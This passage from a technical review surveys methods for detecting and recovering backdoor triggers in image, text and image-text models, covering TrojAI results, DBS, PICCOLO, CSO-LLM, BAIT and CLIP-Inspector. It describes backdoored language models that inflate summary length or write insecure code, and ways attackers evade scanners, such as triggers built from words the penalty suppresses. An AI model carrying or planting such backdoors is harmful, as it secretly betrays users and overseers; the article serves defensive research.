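The object-detection rounds were harder still. Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out in *ODSCAN* that a scanner also has to consider which bounding boxes an attacker might target. If a model recognises 20 classes and evaluates 1,000 boxes in an image, there are 380 ordered pairs of classes. Searching each box separately would mean 380,000 combinations, before considering where to put the trigger.

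Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took an average of about 50 hours per object-detection model, about 300 times the ten-minute limit. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds because it quickly narrows the search to a few class pairs and boxes.

Searches for text triggers can also take many hours, even on small models. In 2026, *CSO-LLM* timed several detection and inversion methods on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using one Nvidia A100. The times ranged from 8 to 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours). The paper's own trigger search adds words one at a time, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the maximum trigger length. Raising that maximum from three tokens to ten would multiply the computation for multi-token triggers by about 11.

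## Do these search methods work on language and image-text models?

An image search adjusts a patch in small steps, and each step leaves a valid image. A text search can't do this because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there are no tokens partway between "tell" and "say". The model looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and gradients cannot pass back through this lookup to the choice of token. Trying every phrase is also impractical, as *CSO-LLM* counts more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases for a vocabulary of 150,000.

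The defender may also have no list of possible targets. A sentiment classifier has two labels, so it needs two searches, but a chatbot can output any text, and an attacker could have chosen any of it as the target.

### Searching over probabilities instead of words

Neural Cleanse's approach carries over if the search adjusts a blend of tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, call their version DBS. For each position in the trigger, it gives every token $c_j$ in the vocabulary a weight $\alpha_j$ and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings $e(c_j)$:

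$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\tau)}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $w_j$ until the model returns the suspected label. A blend of thousands of tokens can easily produce that label without corresponding to any text, because the model's training included no blends.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how blended the result is. Suppose three tokens have $w$ values of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but at 0.2 the first token has a weight of 0.99. DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, because a search that starts at a low temperature gets stuck on single words that fail to activate the backdoor. A real trigger has a very small loss at every temperature, so a larger loss means the search has gone wrong. DBS then adds randomness, and if that fails it returns to a higher temperature.

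PICCOLO, from the same Purdue group, also optimises a probability vector, but over whole words. It then takes the most likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it does not need to recover the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 models. The Purdue group scored between 0.92 and 0.94 in all five of TrojAI's text rounds from March 2021 to January 2022, slightly better than in the early image rounds.

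Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. Unlearning the recovered triggers reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Both methods benefited from TrojAI's labelled models, which a defender could use to set thresholds.

### Generators for text

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator to rewrite text from one class so that the suspect classifier assigns it to another, while keeping most of the original words. The words it adds are the candidate triggers. As in GangSweep, the suspect classifier replaces the discriminator. The generator trains on nonsense text, so the defender needs no clean data.

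T-Miner keeps the added phrases that change the classifier's answer on most inputs, then checks whether any of them produces unusual internal activations. It needs this check because some phrases also change a clean classifier's answer on most inputs. T-Miner was 98.75% accurate on 1,100 models that its developers had trained for five tasks, but in Shen and colleagues' tests, DBS was up to 43 percentage points more accurate than T-Miner.

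The more recent *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter large language model as the generator. It prompts the model to insert possible triggers into text, and repeatedly revises the prompt based on the suspect classifier's responses. Retraining on the results cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14% across 12 combinations of dataset and attack, while accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. But BadLLM-TG needs the poisoned training data, which makes the problem much easier than recovering a trigger from the model alone. In the published example, the generator picked out the trigger "cf" from poisoned sentences before it received any feedback from the classifier. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) needs no separate generator, because it uses reinforcement learning to train the backdoored model to generate its own trigger.

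MESA appears to have no direct counterpart for text, but the observation behind it carries over. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors in language models. The closest method is a detector from SRI that uses mutual information, which MESA maximises to make its triggers varied. SRI uses it to measure memorisation, by calculating how much more likely the end of a passage becomes when the model is given the beginning. An unusually high score may indicate a trigger and response that the model memorised during poisoned training. The method looks for one rare sequence rather than the range of triggers that work.

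### Excluding words that mean the target

Text has its own natural triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive", so a search for a trigger that produces that label turns up mostly words of praise. An attacker would avoid such words because they look out of place in a negative review. A defender could exclude them from the search, but a complete list rarely exists.

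*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) addresses this with a penalty in a greedy search. The search scores every token in the vocabulary and keeps the 20 best. It then tries adding each token to each of these, keeps the 20 best pairs, and repeats the process for triples. With 30,000 tokens, this means scoring about 3 million candidates instead of 27 trillion. The score for a candidate $z$ and target $t$ is

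$$L_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda K_t(z),$$

where a low score is better. $M_t$ is the probability of the correct class minus that of the target, averaged over clean examples. $K_t$ is the cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for the candidate and for ordinary examples of the target class, so words typical of that class score badly.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in five. Their two detection measures separated the five backdoored models from the clean ones. However, they drew the boundary after plotting the results, and all five backdoors used the same phrase. Before the search, they also banned about 3,000 words for each class, which they chose using the model as it was before fine-tuning.

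*CSO-LLM*, from June 2026, drops the explicit list and improves the penalty. It measures the direction in which a candidate moves the activations of a clean example, and penalises movement towards examples of the target class. In one backdoored review classifier, this raised "seriously" from 830th place to 2nd and lowered "Effective" from 1st to 2,354th. The method makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some, and chooses the settings that best expose it.

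The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. The backdoor trigger was either the phrase "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb". A detection counted only if the method identified the right target.

| Method | Backdoored models detected, of 40 | Clean models wrongly flagged, of 10 | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered, of 60 |
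|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CSO-LLM, searching tokens | 38 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, searching embeddings | 35 | 2 | – |
| Token search without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since the same token search without it detected nothing correctly. The poor results for DBS and PICCOLO are harder to interpret because CSO-LLM's developers ran both methods, and neither had the labelled models that TrojAI supplied. PICCOLO did much better on two-class film reviews, detecting 31 of 40 backdoored models at the higher poisoning rate with no false alarms.

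Recovering the actual words is expensive. The token search took 70 times as long as the embedding search, which returns no readable trigger.

An attacker can also choose a trigger made of words that the penalty suppresses. Neither version of CSO-LLM detected any of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". The drawback for the attacker is that other words of praise also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for models trained on "Tell me seriously". A simple filter for out-of-place words also removed the trigger from incoming text.

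### When the model can write anything

All these methods treat the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends CSO-LLM to models that write summaries. Its backdoor makes a summary much longer than the user requested, which costs the user more because providers charge by the token. Poisoning 2% of the requests for short summaries made triggered summaries of court cases six to seven times as long.

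Since there is no target label, the search looks for phrases that lengthen the output. Unless it penalises words that resemble a request for a long summary, it returns words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", which make clean models write more as well. With the penalty, the method detected 154 of 160 models backdoored with neutral phrases and wrongly flagged 13 of 80 clean ones, compared with 66 without it. By the researchers' formula, a full scan of the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters, would take roughly three days on one Nvidia A100, including the choice of settings.

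This is progress towards handling open-ended text, but the defender has to guess what the backdoor does. For example, a search for triggers that make answers longer would not find one that makes the model insert a security flaw into code.

### TrojAI's perfect score and its pessimism

Reese and colleagues report that Purdue and SRI both achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round. This seems to conflict with the same report's description of large language models as a security crisis and its claim that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection computationally infeasible.

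The round was small and its backdoors were simple. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes 12 hidden test models, all versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a limit of 30 minutes per model. About half had a backdoor that made the model give a set response to a fixed word or phrase. If six were backdoored, a random ranking had a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a detector that caught only 61% of such backdoors would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

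Both teams succeeded without searching for the trigger as Neural Cleanse does. SRI used its memorisation score, while Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's response. A language model writes one token at a time, so training on a fixed response teaches it to continue that response once the first token is in place, even if the prompt has no trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts, and flags the model if any token leads to the same continuation across those prompts with very high probability. It therefore only has to find how the response begins, rather than search the enormous number of possible triggers. Across 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods that Purdue had adapted, including DBS.

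Both conclusions can therefore be right. Detection is feasible if the backdoor produces a fixed response. The judgement of infeasibility concerns a wider class of attacks, in which the trigger might be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Taken literally, that judgement is too broad, because BAIT met the time limit and the search for length backdoors finished on a larger model. No result so far shows that a defender can search for an unknown trigger and an unknown behaviour when both can vary freely.

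Tests of a newer approach gave similar results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, that samples text from the suspect model because the model may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target. In tests on six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

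*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP, an image-text model, classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. The input is still an image, so a defender can search for a trigger by gradient descent on the pixels. In one common form of prompt tuning, a provider leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small network that adjusts the text prompt for each image. A malicious provider can plant the backdoor in this network rather than in the encoders, so that a tiny change to the picture greatly alters the text embeddings.

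*CLIP-Inspector* (April 2026) searches for one perturbation per class that works on unlabelled images from outside the task. The perturbation can change each colour value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. The search maximises the gap between the suspected class's score and the next highest score, and needs only 32 steps. The detector then looks for a class whose perturbation has both an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss. For one attack, the recovered triggers succeeded 91% of the time for the infected class and 5% for the others.

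The test set had 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 (94%) correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.687 for a newer pixel-based search and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. The AUC is better evidence than the accuracy, because calling every model backdoored would have been 80% accurate. Ten clean models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. All three errors came from datasets with classes that the model distinguished poorly.

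Neural Cleanse was badly suited to this test because its penalty favours small patches, and the attacks mostly used faint or image-wide changes. CLIP-Inspector, by contrast, used the same limit on pixel changes as the main attack. It also found blended and warping triggers with that limit, so it does not depend entirely on an exact match. It scanned 50 classes in under an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours. Fine-tuning on CLIP-Inspector's triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 6% with no loss of accuracy.

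Some attacks on image-text models require a trigger in both inputs, such as a patch in the picture and a particular word in the question about it, so searching either input alone will miss the backdoor. SRI's TIJO optimises the two triggers together, replacing tokens in the text and adjusting the features that an object detector extracts from the picture. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the AUC for such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92.
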